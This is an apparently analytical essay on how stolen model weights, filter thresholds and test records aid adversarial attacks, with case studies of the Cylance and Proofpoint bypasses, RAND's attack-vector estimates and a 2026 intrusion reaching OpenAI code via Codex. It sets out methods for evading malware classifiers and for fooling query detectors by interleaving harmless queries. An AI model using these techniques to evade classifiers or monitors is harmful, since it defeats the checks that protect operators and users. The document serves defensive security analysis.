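An input or output filter may be a small model, with its own weights, that scores each text or file and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. If a chat model has a trillion weights and its filter has a hundred million, each stored in two bytes, the chat model takes up 2 terabytes and the filter 200 megabytes, one ten-thousandth as much. Yet when the filter blocks a request, the user gets no answer, regardless of what the chat model would have written.

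How much an intruder gains from access to a filter depends on how the product combines its parts. In many products, any one part can block a request, so the attacker has to get past both the filter and the main model, which may refuse on its own. In other products, one part can overrule the rest, and the attacker only has to get that part to allow the request.

Cylance, an antivirus product, worked in the second way. Researchers studied how it scored the reputation of files and worked out which attributes raised or lowered the score. According to PromptRiskDB, they found a secondary model whose favourable verdicts overrode those of the main detector, so they could bypass the main detector without fooling it. They found the override by analysing the product, but an intruder could have learned of it from the code that combines the two verdicts or from a design diagram.

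Knowing the threshold lets an attacker calculate how far the score has to fall. In the worked example, the white-box attacker had to change each feature by 0.06 to bring a score of 0.6 down to the spam filter's threshold of zero. An attacker who has the weights but knows only that the threshold is between −0.4 and 0 has to plan for −0.4 to be sure of success without testing, which takes a change of 0.10 to each feature. Learning the exact threshold would cut that change by two-fifths.

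Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to modify a malicious file to evade detection. Kaspersky set the threshold of its test network so that only one harmless file in 100,000 would cause a false alarm. At that setting, the network missed about 40 percent of the malicious files in the test collection. Anyone who had both the network and the threshold could privately run a collection of malicious files through it and keep those that passed. Those files would still have to get past the other parts of the product.

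An operator who suspects that someone has stolen a threshold can change it within minutes, but a stolen filter stays useful to the attacker until its developers retrain it. The operator has limited room to tighten the threshold, because stricter blocking causes more false alarms. An attacker can allow for a change by aiming for a score well inside the permitted range.

### Records of tests and experiments

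Developers collect inputs that made the model fail, such as images it misread or prompts that got past its safeguards, so that they can test later versions on them. Such a record may give an attacker a finished adversarial example, which they can use without calculating a gradient or training a surrogate. The example stops working when the developers correct the failure, which can take much longer than fixing an ordinary software bug.

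Internal test sets also reveal which inputs the developers don't try before each release. An intruder can use this to look for failures that the tests don't cover. If the intruder finds one, the model will still pass its tests even though the intruder already knows how to defeat it.

Kaspersky's article describes the company's own tests of several defences, which gives an idea of what such records can contain. Distillation, in which a second model learns from the scores of the first, did not protect the network, and neither did adding random noise to the training data. A third method, which scored each file several times with parts of the network switched off at random, caught half of the adversarial files but also flagged about a tenth of the ordinary ones. The researchers also looked for a single addition that would disguise any malicious file, but their best candidates worked in no more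 than 30 percent of cases.

An attacker who found these negative results in an unpublished report would learn which defences to ignore and which shortcuts to skip. The same article describes monotonic networks, in which adding material to a file can only raise its score. An attacker who read that the company had adopted one would know that adding material to lower the score was pointless.

Experiment logs are less direct evidence about the model, though they sometimes show how the developers chose a threshold. An intruder can work out from a log which of several hundred checkpoints became the product and which version of the dataset went into it. Most of the numbers are little help in predicting where the model will fail, and they lose their relevance when a new run replaces the old one.

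### Documents, messages and what people know

Weights are the easiest of these assets to keep in one place, since a company can store them on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, contrasts weights with algorithmic insights, which are the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights are spread over developers' hard drives, code, documentation, messages and people's memories. An adversary seeking a training recipe may therefore be able to copy the code, take an internal document or get a developer to talk.

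The RAND report is about the copying of progress, not attacks on deployed models. According to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A rival who steals such improvements can catch up without doing the research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relied largely on the judgement of 20 experts and didn't try to estimate the damage from particular thefts, so their report can't show how much a stolen document would help someone design an adversarial example.

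Several of their observations still apply to such attacks. They find no strong link between the strategic value of an insight and how easy it is to protect, because some of the most important ideas are short enough to pass on in a conversation. A filter's threshold, the name of a base model, or an engineer's remark that the filter works poorly in one language is just as short. The number of people who need the information for their work also matters. Engineers who run a product may have to know its thresholds even if they never work with the weights.

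A thief needs far more resources to use stolen insights than to use stolen attack information. RAND points out that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and staff to carry it out. Using a description of a filter's blind spot requires almost none of these. RAND also considers an insight more valuable if it works across many kinds of models. A stolen threshold, by contrast, is useful only against the product it belongs to.

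Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide an insight's shelf life into how long it stays relevant and how long it takes others to discover it independently. For an attack on a deployed model, the first period ends when the developer changes the relevant part, and the second ends when outsiders work out the same thing by querying the product. They also ask whether outsiders can infer an insight from a system's behaviour. If a hundred test messages would reveal a filter's threshold, reading it in a document saves an intruder only those messages. The document is worth considerably more if the operator limits queries or hides the filter's score.

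## How much inside knowledge adds

An intruder can learn a great deal about a model and gain little by it, if an outsider could have fooled the model anyway. The second premise therefore concerns a difference. Let S be the probability that an attack succeeds, c what the attacker spends, and r the risk that the operator notices. The added value of inside knowledge is

V(c, r) = S_inside(c, r) − S_outside(c, r)

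where both attackers have the same c and r.

Suppose an attack designed on a stolen copy always works, and an outsider's attack works one time in five. With a single attempt each, V is 80 percentage points. If the operator tolerates five attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, the outsider's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, and V drops to 33 points. With ten attempts, V is 11 points. The value of a break-in therefore depends partly on how many failed attempts the operator tolerates, which is unrelated to the model itself.

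A break-in costs money and carries risk. An attacker deciding whether to attempt one has to weigh both, and may find that the same money buys enough queries to attack the model from outside. A defender who has just found an intruder among the model files only needs to ask how much the inside knowledge adds to later attacks, because the intruder has already spent the money and taken the risk.

Experiments seldom measure V in this form. Researchers usually fix how far the attacker may change each input and then compare success rates. Some use a ratio rather than a difference. *StyleAT* (2026), a paper on attacks against face recognition, defines a transferability score as the black-box success rate divided by the white-box success rate, averaged over the target models. A score of 1 means the attacker does as well without access to the target model as with it.

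### The same model with and without its weights

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, attacked two versions of a ResNet-18 image classifier, one trained normally and the other trained on adversarial examples, the standard way to harden a model. Their white-box attack was projected gradient descent. Their black-box attack, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and uses the model's scores to decide which to keep. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of pictures each version still classified correctly.

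| | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.07 | 82.60 |
| Square Attack (queries only) | 42.67 | 81.32 |
| Projected gradient descent (weights) | 2.25 | 51.59 |

Having the weights let an attacker remove about 40 more points of accuracy from the ordinary model than queries alone did, and 30 more from the hardened one. An attacker with only queries did 55 percent of the damage that the weights made possible on the ordinary model, but only 4 percent on the hardened one. Hardening stopped almost everything this attacker could do, while an attacker with the weights could still remove 31 points. A developer who hardens a model this way should therefore expect attackers to depend more on stealing it. Square Attack would do better with more queries, so these gaps hold only for the effort that Eykholt and colleagues allowed.

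Both figures are larger than the roughly 19 points that DeepSteal gained over a good black-box attack by using stolen bits. In Kaspersky's exercise, the gain was near zero, since the grey-box attack succeeded about as often as the white-box one.

### Attacks designed on other models

An outsider who can't query the target has to design the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) examines when it does, using 60 models trained to tell real pictures of faces from manipulated ones. The detectors differed in their backbone architecture (six types), their pretraining task (general photographs or face recognition), and the kinds of manipulation in their later training data (five sets, one of which combined the other four). For each detector, the researchers altered 2,000 fake pictures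 so that it would accept them as real, then tested them on the other 59.

AutoAttack, a standard combination of methods, fooled another detector with 7.21 percent of the fakes on average. A second attack, which slightly rotates, shifts and blurs the picture with noise during the search so that the change doesn't depend on exact pixel positions, succeeded 19.52 percent of the time. An outsider with one surrogate and one attempt would usually fail. Even compared with the second attack, full knowledge of the target could raise the success rate by up to 80 percentage points.

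The outsider may do much better with a collection of surrogates. Mamede and colleagues also counted a picture as a success if any eligible surrogate had produced a version that worked. They excluded surrogates with the target's network design and those whose training data contained all the target's fakes. The success rate rose to 64.48 percent, so inside knowledge could add at most 36 percentage points.

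This second figure assumes that the attacker picks the right version every time. For a detector trained on one kind of manipulation, 30 surrogates are eligible, so two attacks produce 60 versions of every picture. Without feedback, the outsider can't tell which will work. The outsider could upload all 60, but an operator who keeps any record of uploads would then have 60 nearly identical faces on file, while the intruder needs to upload only one. If both run the same risk of being noticed, V is probably much closer to 80 than to 36.

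Mamede and colleagues also measured how much partial knowledge helps by comparing pairs of detectors that shared one characteristic with pairs that didn't, while holding the others constant. AutoAttack succeeded 22 percentage points more often when the surrogate had the target's exact architecture. With the other attack, sharing the first training task added 21 points and sharing the later training data added 19. An intruder might find both the architecture and the first training task in a single configuration file. These results make the architecture look more useful than the experiments of Oliynyk and colleagues did, although those experiments measured how well a surrogate imitated the target rather than how well attacks transferred to it.

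In other settings, inside knowledge adds less to an attack. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) covers detectors that recognise AI-generated pictures by trying to reconstruct them. Attacks designed without knowing the target's training source or method cut accuracy to about 50 percent, the level of guessing. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because the attack was meant to make real pictures look fake and fake ones look real, and it did not do both equally. A detector that called every picture fake would also score 50 percent on an evenly mixed test set, but a forger could not get a fake past it.

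*Beyond Crash* (2026) tests an attack on self-driving cars that uses a pattern designed for the camera to see. The researchers designed the pattern on one driving model and tried it on two versions of a related model, to imitate a car whose software has changed since the attacker obtained a copy. The pattern scored 100 percent on one measure of success, and on the other it did about as well as when the attacker knew the target model's weights. The models differed in some layers but used the same type of network for vision. A stolen model may therefore remain useful to an attacker even after the developer replaces it with a close relative.

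However, an attacker who has stolen the weights of a different model can do worse than an outsider who can query the target. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), an attack on face recognition succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, and mostly more than 90 percent, on the model whose weights the attacker had. It was less successful on two other models, where it also did worse than a black-box attack that had some information about them.

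Success rates also don't show whether the attacker knows beforehand that an attack will work. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks and other known black-box methods don't guarantee success. Someone with an exact copy of the model can run the finished input through it and see the result. If the deployed version is the same and the input arrives unaltered, the result will be the same. Knowing the result in advance matters little to a spammer who sends a million messages, but a great deal to the adversary Comiter describes, who saves the attack for one important occasion.

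### Cylance: a model on the customer's computer

The antivirus company Cylance built its product around a neural network, which it shipped to customers as part of the software. In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber describes how its researchers defeated the product. They began with its detailed log, which recorded a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. They then studied the program's code, along with patents and public talks about it. Eventually they could run the scoring component by itself on their own computer and test as many files as they liked.

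The network used about 7,000 features, too many to study one at a time. The researchers also found a mechanism that can overrule the network and works like a list of exceptions. According to PromptRiskDB, this override let them get past the main detector without fooling it. In Skylight Cyber's account, however, the researchers considered imitating a program on the list but gave up the idea because the imitation would have had to match in thousands of features. The list included a popular computer game, and they guessed that Cylance had retrained the network to accept the game and that the network now favoured any file containing the game's text. They confirmed the guess by adding text from the game to a well-known hacking tool, which raised the tool's score from −852 to 999.

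They report that the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on 88.54 percent of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center's public notice of the flaw, reports that the method worked 50 percent of the time in Cylance's own tests. According to SC Media, the company disputed the description "universal bypass". Cylance issued a patch three days after it learned of the problem and said the flaw was fully fixed. In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the method still worked on the home edition. The CERT Coordination Center thought the patch would stop this particular text, but that other texts could almost certainly exploit the remaining features.

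The researchers mainly gained a method they could reuse, which a comparison of success on one file would miss. They say they could always get a given malicious program past a given antivirus product, but each one took time and expertise. They then studied the model, without calculating gradients, and found one simple change that worked on most files. The CERT notice warned that unsophisticated attackers could use it too. The first success may have taken more work than usual, but later ones took almost none.

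The researchers needed only a customer's copy of the software to do all this. Breaking into Cylance would have helped a little. The product contained coded fingerprints of the text it looked for, so the researchers had to guess the text, which someone inside the development environment could probably have read in plain form.

### Proofpoint: scores in returned mail

Outsiders had no direct access to Proofpoint's email filter, but they could see its scores because the product wrote them into the headers of the messages it scanned, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. At a conference, Pearce and Landers (2019) presented code for collecting these scores and training what they called a copy-cat model on them (*Proofpoint Functional Extraction*). According to Eykholt and colleagues, the researchers obtained their data by sending many emails through the service, and could then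 use white-box methods on the copy to design messages that would evade the original.

The attacker needed to be able to send mail and get some of it back. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that a message to a nonexistent recipient could pass through the filter to the customer's mail server, which returned it to the sender with the scores still in the headers. Customers could prevent this by having the filter check recipients first, or by leaving the scores out of the headers.

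Proofpoint disputed that the copy was much use. It said the researchers had modelled an intermediate score, which the product did not use directly to block spam. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. It rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. A vendor has reasons to play down a flaw, and the notice gives no measured rate at which such messages got through. If the company's description is accurate, though, even a copy stolen from inside Proofpoint would soon fall behind the product, and couldn't predict how a filter had adjusted to one recipient.

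While the filter returned its scores to anyone who asked, attackers had little reason to break in to learn them. Once the headers no longer include the scores, an outsider can see only whether a message arrived, so a stolen copy of the filter becomes more valuable by comparison.

### Whether an operator would see the queries

The two cases support the objection to the second premise that outsiders manage well enough without a break-in. The older experiment on MetaMind also supports it, since it succeeded using only the service's own answers. If an operator answers unlimited queries and never examines them, V shrinks to the expense that the intruder saves.

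An operator who examines incoming queries may notice that an attacker is sending nearly identical pictures. Eykholt and colleagues tested three detectors for this. One compares pictures pixel by pixel and raises an alarm if no pixel differs by more than the attack's limit. The other two, including the published method Blacklight, reduce each picture to a short fingerprint that similar pictures are likely to share, and raise an alarm when two fingerprints match. Each detector stored the last 50 queries.

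With no detector, Square Attack fooled both the ordinary and the hardened classifier in all 100 trials each, after an average of 63 queries on the ordinary one and 72 on the hardened one. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy table, where the same attack barely affected the hardened classifier, so these counts are better for comparing the detectors than for predicting an attacker's effort. With a detector, the attacker had to fool the classifier before raising an alarm. The detectors caught Square Attack in 66 to 83 of 100 trials on the ordinary classifier and 76 to 92 on the hardened one, typically after about 17 to 34 queries.

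These are good results against an attacker who makes no effort to hide. Eykholt and colleagues then had the attacker send harmless pictures between the suspicious ones. Square Attack had won 13 trials against Blacklight on the hardened model. It won 16 with 7 rounds of harmless queries in each gap, 19 with 15 rounds, and 23 with 35 rounds. They report that the attacker wins almost every time with still longer gaps, because the detector no longer stores the last suspicious query when the next one arrives. The extra queries take time and sometimes cost money, and an attacker who underestimates the detector's memory gets caught. An attacker with several accounts can also spread the queries among them. The operator then has to compare each query with those of all users and worry about false alarms.

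The white-box attack in the simulation also queried the deployed classifier several times, and the detectors caught it even more often on the hardened model, in 87 to 94 of 100 trials. An intruder with a copy of the model would run those queries on the copy and submit only the finished input. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help against an attacker who already has a finished input. Good query detection therefore raises V, because it hinders outsiders but not an intruder who has stolen the model. It also gives intruders another reason to read configuration files. The length of the detector's memory is a single number, and an intruder who knows it no longer has to guess how many harmless queries to send.

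### What attackers do in practice

Real attackers don't seem to use the methods in the research literature much. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a deployed system for detecting phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. A few of the pages showed signs of adversarial changes, but none of the changes came from a published attack. The pages' makers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, which didn't require the detector's weights. In 2018, two fraudsters in China passed a face recognition check, also without needing the model's weights. They made deepfake videos from photographs, used a modified phone to feed them directly to the app, and tried until it worked. They then used the identities to issue fake tax invoices.

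Researchers can also assume the attacker has information that would make the attack unnecessary. *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (2023) concerns a model that flags improper look-ups of patient files. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes additional requests so that the improper one stands out less. If the attacker knows the hospital's complete access log, the improper request goes undetected 77 percent of the time and the additional requests 100 percent. With only part of the log, the first rate falls by 7 percentage points to 70 percent, and the second by 75 points to 25 percent. Eykholt and colleagues, who examine the paper at length, calculate that even the partial version would require about 24,700 log entries a week, while a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would know of 140. Someone in the hospital's IT department might have the whole log,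 but could probably bypass the model without using this attack.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work on AI in industry what outsiders can reach in their projects. Each of the six attacks they asked about, including adversarial examples, was possible in some projects. But research on black-box attacks often assumed more queries than a real attacker would get. Companies tended to either let people query the model and see its outputs or give them no access. The participants volunteered through social media, professional forums and personal contacts, so they may not be typical.

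This survey partly supports the premise. If outsiders get few queries or none, S_outside is lower in practice than in the experiments, and a break-in adds more. But Grosse and colleagues also found that industrial datasets often have fewer features than research datasets, which helps outsiders because they then need fewer queries to estimate a gradient one feature at a time.

The evidence about phishing also doesn't show what a more determined attacker would do. Criminals who can try thousands of victims have little reason to study one model closely, but someone willing to break into a developer's network has presumably already rejected the easier options. Cylance's case also shows that knowledge of a model can be useful without gradients. Still, the record makes it less likely that an unexplained intrusion is preparation for an adversarial example.

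A thief who steals a general-purpose model may have no need to attack the deployed one. A thief who wants forbidden answers can run the stolen copy without the operator's filters and ask it, in which case the theft itself is the harm. Attacking the deployed copy makes sense only when it can do something the stolen one can't, such as open a border gate after recognizing a face, or read the email of a company's customers. As companies give general models more of this kind of access, thieves have more reason to practice attacks on a stolen copy.

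### Secrecy as a defence

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a model that is safe only while its weights are secret is badly designed, and the remedy is a better model. Experience with secret defences supports this. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues showed that most proposed defences against adversarial examples worked by hiding the model's gradients. Attackers who knew how a defence worked could easily get past it. Athalye and colleagues concluded that researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and has unlimited attempts, and that limiting the attacker's computing power in such a test is artificial.

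The comparison with cryptography fails because a model has no equivalent of a key, which is short, separate from the method, and easy to replace. A model's weights are both the mechanism and the secret, and replacing them means training again. Developers also have no design that meets the standard. The hardened classifier above uses the best-established method, and an attacker with its weights still reduced it to 51.59 percent. Eykholt and colleagues object that the rule has also led researchers to ignore ordinary protections, such as limits on queries, because these don't improve the model itself. Their objection applies to outsiders, but someone with a stolen copy can make unlimited attempts. It is reasonable to test a model as though the attacker had a copy, while still keeping it from them.

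If anyone can download a model's weights, an attacker learns nothing more about the model by breaking in. An attacker can still learn about a product built on it, because the company may have fine-tuned the model on private data, put a filter in front of it, or not disclosed which public model it started from. Much of what the attacker gains is then in a few small files.

In Comiter's radar example, the enemy owns the aircraft, so it can build the dataset itself. It can even alter its aircraft to distort the data that the other side collects. Comiter presents this as a case for a suitability test, in which an organisation weighs a system's vulnerability to attack against its benefits and the alternatives before deciding to use AI. He thinks such a system may fail the test.

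The example may overstate how much the enemy has. The enemy would record the signatures with its own radar and choose its own network design, so its surrogate would differ from the target in the same respects that reduced transfer between the deepfake detectors. It also couldn't test its attack on the real system before a battle. The model's weights, or even just the network design and the radar signal processing, would therefore still be worth stealing. The example does show that protecting the dataset alone can achieve very little when the adversary controls the things the data describe.

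### Where the premise is strong and where it is weak

The case for the premise is strongest when outsiders can neither query a model freely nor imitate it well, and the model protects something the attacker wants. A military recognition system fits if its sensors are hard to copy. So does a bank's fraud model or a private content filter, if it returns only a yes or no and its operator blocks accounts after a few suspicious attempts. Attackers who must avoid a visible failure gain the most from rehearsal. For such systems, V might be tens of points on a single attempt, and theft of the weights deserves an urgent response. Knowledge of the network design or the training data is worth less, perhaps 20 points each if the deepfake results carry over.

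Breaking into a developer's systems gives an attacker little advantage when customers install the software themselves, because buying a copy is easier. It also adds little against services that return detailed scores to anyone and don't monitor their use, and against filters that change faster than an intruder can use a stolen version. If a product is built on public weights, an intrusion can reveal only the private additions.

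The value of inside knowledge is harder to judge for large chat models that run on a company's own servers. Ordinary users can already find some jailbreaks, and a thief who only wants forbidden answers can get them from the stolen copy. The premise is more convincing where the deployed model can access other people's data or act on their behalf, and where its operator watches for repeated attempts. But the measurements above come mostly from image classifiers, and the size of V for chat models remains uncertain.

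## How outsiders get in

An attacker who wants to rehearse an attack on a stolen model, or just read where its filter is weak, first has to reach the files. The third premise is that intruders or insiders can do so. The evidence about outsiders consists of expert estimates of which attackers can use which methods, and a few publicly known intrusions at AI companies. In the cases described below, outsiders reached employees' discussions and a private code repository, but nobody has reported that they reached the weights.

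### RAND's 38 attack vectors

The most detailed estimates are in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on what it would take to protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. It lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, from ones with a published fix to ones the vendor hasn't discovered |
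| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords, extending the reach of a captured account |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in encryption and log-in systems |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure copies of the data, a weaker second way to log in |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, copying a model through its answers |
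| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment, reaching computers with no network connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Anything from planting a small device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Outside services and equipment, outside code, vendors who hold information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired |

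RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. The list is therefore mainly a record of attacks that have worked against computer systems in general, and only its AI-specific category depends much on forecasts.

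The list covers only theft of weights. RAND leaves out architecture, training data and source code, although it considers them important. Two of the vectors, model extraction and distillation, copy a model by querying it, so they don't require a break-in. Most of the others would work just as well for reading a filter's settings or a list of known failures.

RAND assumes that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. It describes the architecture as much smaller and easier to take, even in an engineer's memory, and more people need to know it for their work. Filters, thresholds and test records are small too. Much of what would help someone design an adversarial example is therefore probably easier to steal than the weights.

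### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes, which it calls operational capacities, by the resources behind them. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can.

| Capacity | Kind of operation |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts, and untargeted attacks that experienced hackers send to everyone at once |
| OC2 | Moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professional hackers and capable groups |
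| OC3 | Operations by major criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year |
| OC5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several. An intelligence agency might routinely run OC4 operations against technology companies but reserve OC5 operations, in which a team tailors its research to a single target, for very few of them.

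Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five capacities. A system at SL3 can probably stop attackers up to OC3. RAND assigned most measures to the lowest level at which attackers could feasibly use the attack vector being countered. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor log-in and regular software updates. At SL2, the organisation keeps weights only on servers and brings in outside reviewers. SL3 reduces the number of people with access to the weights and requires them to work through an interface that hinders copying. SL4 isolates the storage that holds the weights.

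RAND interviewed 32 experts to decide which attackers could use which vectors. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four had previously worked at such companies. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. They rated how feasible vectors were for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them the provisional scores for correction and held workshops where they could debate them. The final scores only roughly reflect the middle of the experts' opinions, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors.

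A score estimates how likely one operation is to succeed with one vector against an average technology company at SL1. Success means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights. Reaching them may take several such steps. If an intrusion needs three steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, one operation in eight will succeed. If ten groups try independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

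1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74 percent

These numbers are invented, but they show why a company with many enemies can be in danger even when each attempt will probably fail. RAND makes the same point about repeated attempts. Attackers would be less likely to succeed at each step against a company with better defences than SL1.

Eight of the 38 vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. That leaves as many as 30 that attackers less capable than a state might manage. The number open to outsiders may be lower, because each score reflects the most capable attacker in the class, and OC3 includes employees. A high OC3 score may therefore reflect the abilities of a disgruntled engineer, who can do more than a criminal group could from outside.

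The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about the weaker attackers. They disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and what OC4 and OC5 operations can achieve. Most agreed that nobody really knows how feasible the AI-specific attack methods are. The estimates are therefore most reliable for criminals using familiar methods and least reliable for states, which are the attackers most likely to plan a white-box attack on a military system.

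RAND thinks its scores may be too low. States develop methods years before anyone else discovers them, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. Analysts also tend to misjudge cost. They may estimate that a web browser flaw costs $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has it can reuse it for much less. Under the second premise, such an attacker may find a break-in worthwhile even if the inside knowledge raises the later attack's chance of success by only a few percentage points.

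### Routes through people and procedures

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the same framework to the know-how behind AI systems for the 2026 report on algorithmic insights. They identified 44 attack vectors, also in nine categories. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's staffing and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5.

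An amateur and a major intelligence agency are on much the same footing here, because much of the risk comes from employees who reveal things by accident, in a conference talk or a conversation at a party. Listening to them requires little skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention that someone can pick up an insight from a screen they happen to see, which would not set off an intrusion alarm.

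The experts in the earlier report disagreed about human intelligence, while those in the later one rated it as highly feasible. These findings are compatible because the first group was judging how to steal terabytes of weights and the second how to obtain an idea. Few employees could steal a frontier model's weights, but many could explain how its filter works. However, the later rating covers both a competitor who overhears a remark and an employee who sells a document, so it doesn't show how much an outsider can obtain without a willing insider.

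The later report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that fewer machines hold it and fewer people know all of it. The lower levels of protection require little beyond good industry practice. The third level adds formal classification of data, separate network segments and a programme against insider threats. The highest levels would change how researchers work by isolating their facilities and limiting their travel and communication.

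Companies may choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. This could be reasonable if the company mainly fears that somebody will steal and run its model. But if descriptions of its filters are stored with the less protected material, a criminal group could read them without trying to reach the weights.

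### Why these environments are exposed

AI companies have to give many people access to valuable files. RAND notes that researchers need to know a model's architecture to improve it, and engineers need to know it to make the model run efficiently. Most of them don't need to copy the full weights, so a company can restrict copying more easily. An outsider who takes over an ordinary researcher's account can read whatever that researcher could.

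RAND considers five settings in which the work takes place: training, research on trained models, use within the company, the public API, and copies that run at another organisation. Weights move between these settings, and each extra copy needs its own protection. Companies can't isolate every copy, because customers expect the API to answer at any time and the machines behind it must hold the weights. RAND therefore asks companies at SL2 to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems before they attempt anything more elaborate.

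Training clusters create a similar problem on a smaller scale. When several teams run jobs on the same machines and keep files in shared storage, an intruder who takes over one account may be able to reach other teams' data. One defense is a zero-trust design, which checks every request, even those from inside the network. RAND recommends some form of it at SL1 and progressively stricter forms at SL2, SL3 and SL4.

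Code in these environments changes quickly and depends on packages that outsiders wrote. Each package gives attackers another possible way in, as the malicious PyTorch component of 2022 showed. RAND calls for reviewing outside software before use and for updating more often as the security level rises. Frequent updates fix known flaws sooner, but they can also bring in a tampered version before anyone has noticed it. At SL3, the emphasis is on reducing the attack surface, which is everything an outsider can try to exploit. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability".

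Developers collect much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they don't have exclusive control of it. An intruder who wants the training set might copy it from a labelling contractor with weaker security, and the copying would not appear in the developer's own records.

Cloud tools add a less visible connection. When someone logs in, a service usually issues a token, a string of characters it then accepts instead of a password. Employees also let one service act for them on another. For example, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, authorise it to work on code in their accounts on GitHub, a site for storing and editing code. Someone who takes over a user's Codex account may then reach that code without attacking GitHub.

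Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a flaw in this connection. SecurityWeek reports that they could obtain tokens for repositories and private code, and could automate the attack to compromise several users of one repository. Each token was short-lived, but a program could have used it before it expired. According to BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* (2026), OpenAI fixed the flaw on January 22, 2026, limited what the tokens could reach on January 30, and classified the flaw as critical, its highest priority, on February 5. The attack was a demonstration, and it concerned OpenAI's customers as much as OpenAI. Six months later, a different group used a different flaw to reach OpenAI's own code through Codex.

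### The Hacktron intrusion of July 2026

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron AI, a company that looks for security flaws, had been examining leading AI companies for some months when they turned to OpenAI's public help forum. The forum ran on servers belonging to Discourse, which makes forum software and hosts it for customers. Users and employees could log in with their OpenAI accounts. According to Hacktron AI's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), the researchers suspected that whoever controlled the forum might be able to use it to get into other OpenAI services.

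On July 23, the researchers began studying how the forum handled uploaded pictures. The forum passed some pictures to a third-party component with a known kind of memory error. The component's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier but hadn't labelled the change as a security fix, which may be why the forum software still included a version with the error. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to find the flaw and write a program that exploited it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one, but it worked only with a standard protection switched off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of July 24, and the researchers had a working version by the next morning. They tested it on their own hosted forum and then used it on OpenAI's.

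The rest took less than a day. All times are on July 25, in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers control the forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI through its bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws |
| 13:30–15:30 | They enter an employee's account, propose a change in a private repository, update the report and stop |
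| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side of the problem |

The researchers could take the tokens of people who logged in to the forum. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint says they were surprised to find that these tokens also worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees. Hacktron AI says it compromised several employees' accounts without the victims having to click on anything. At least one of those employees had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code on GitHub.

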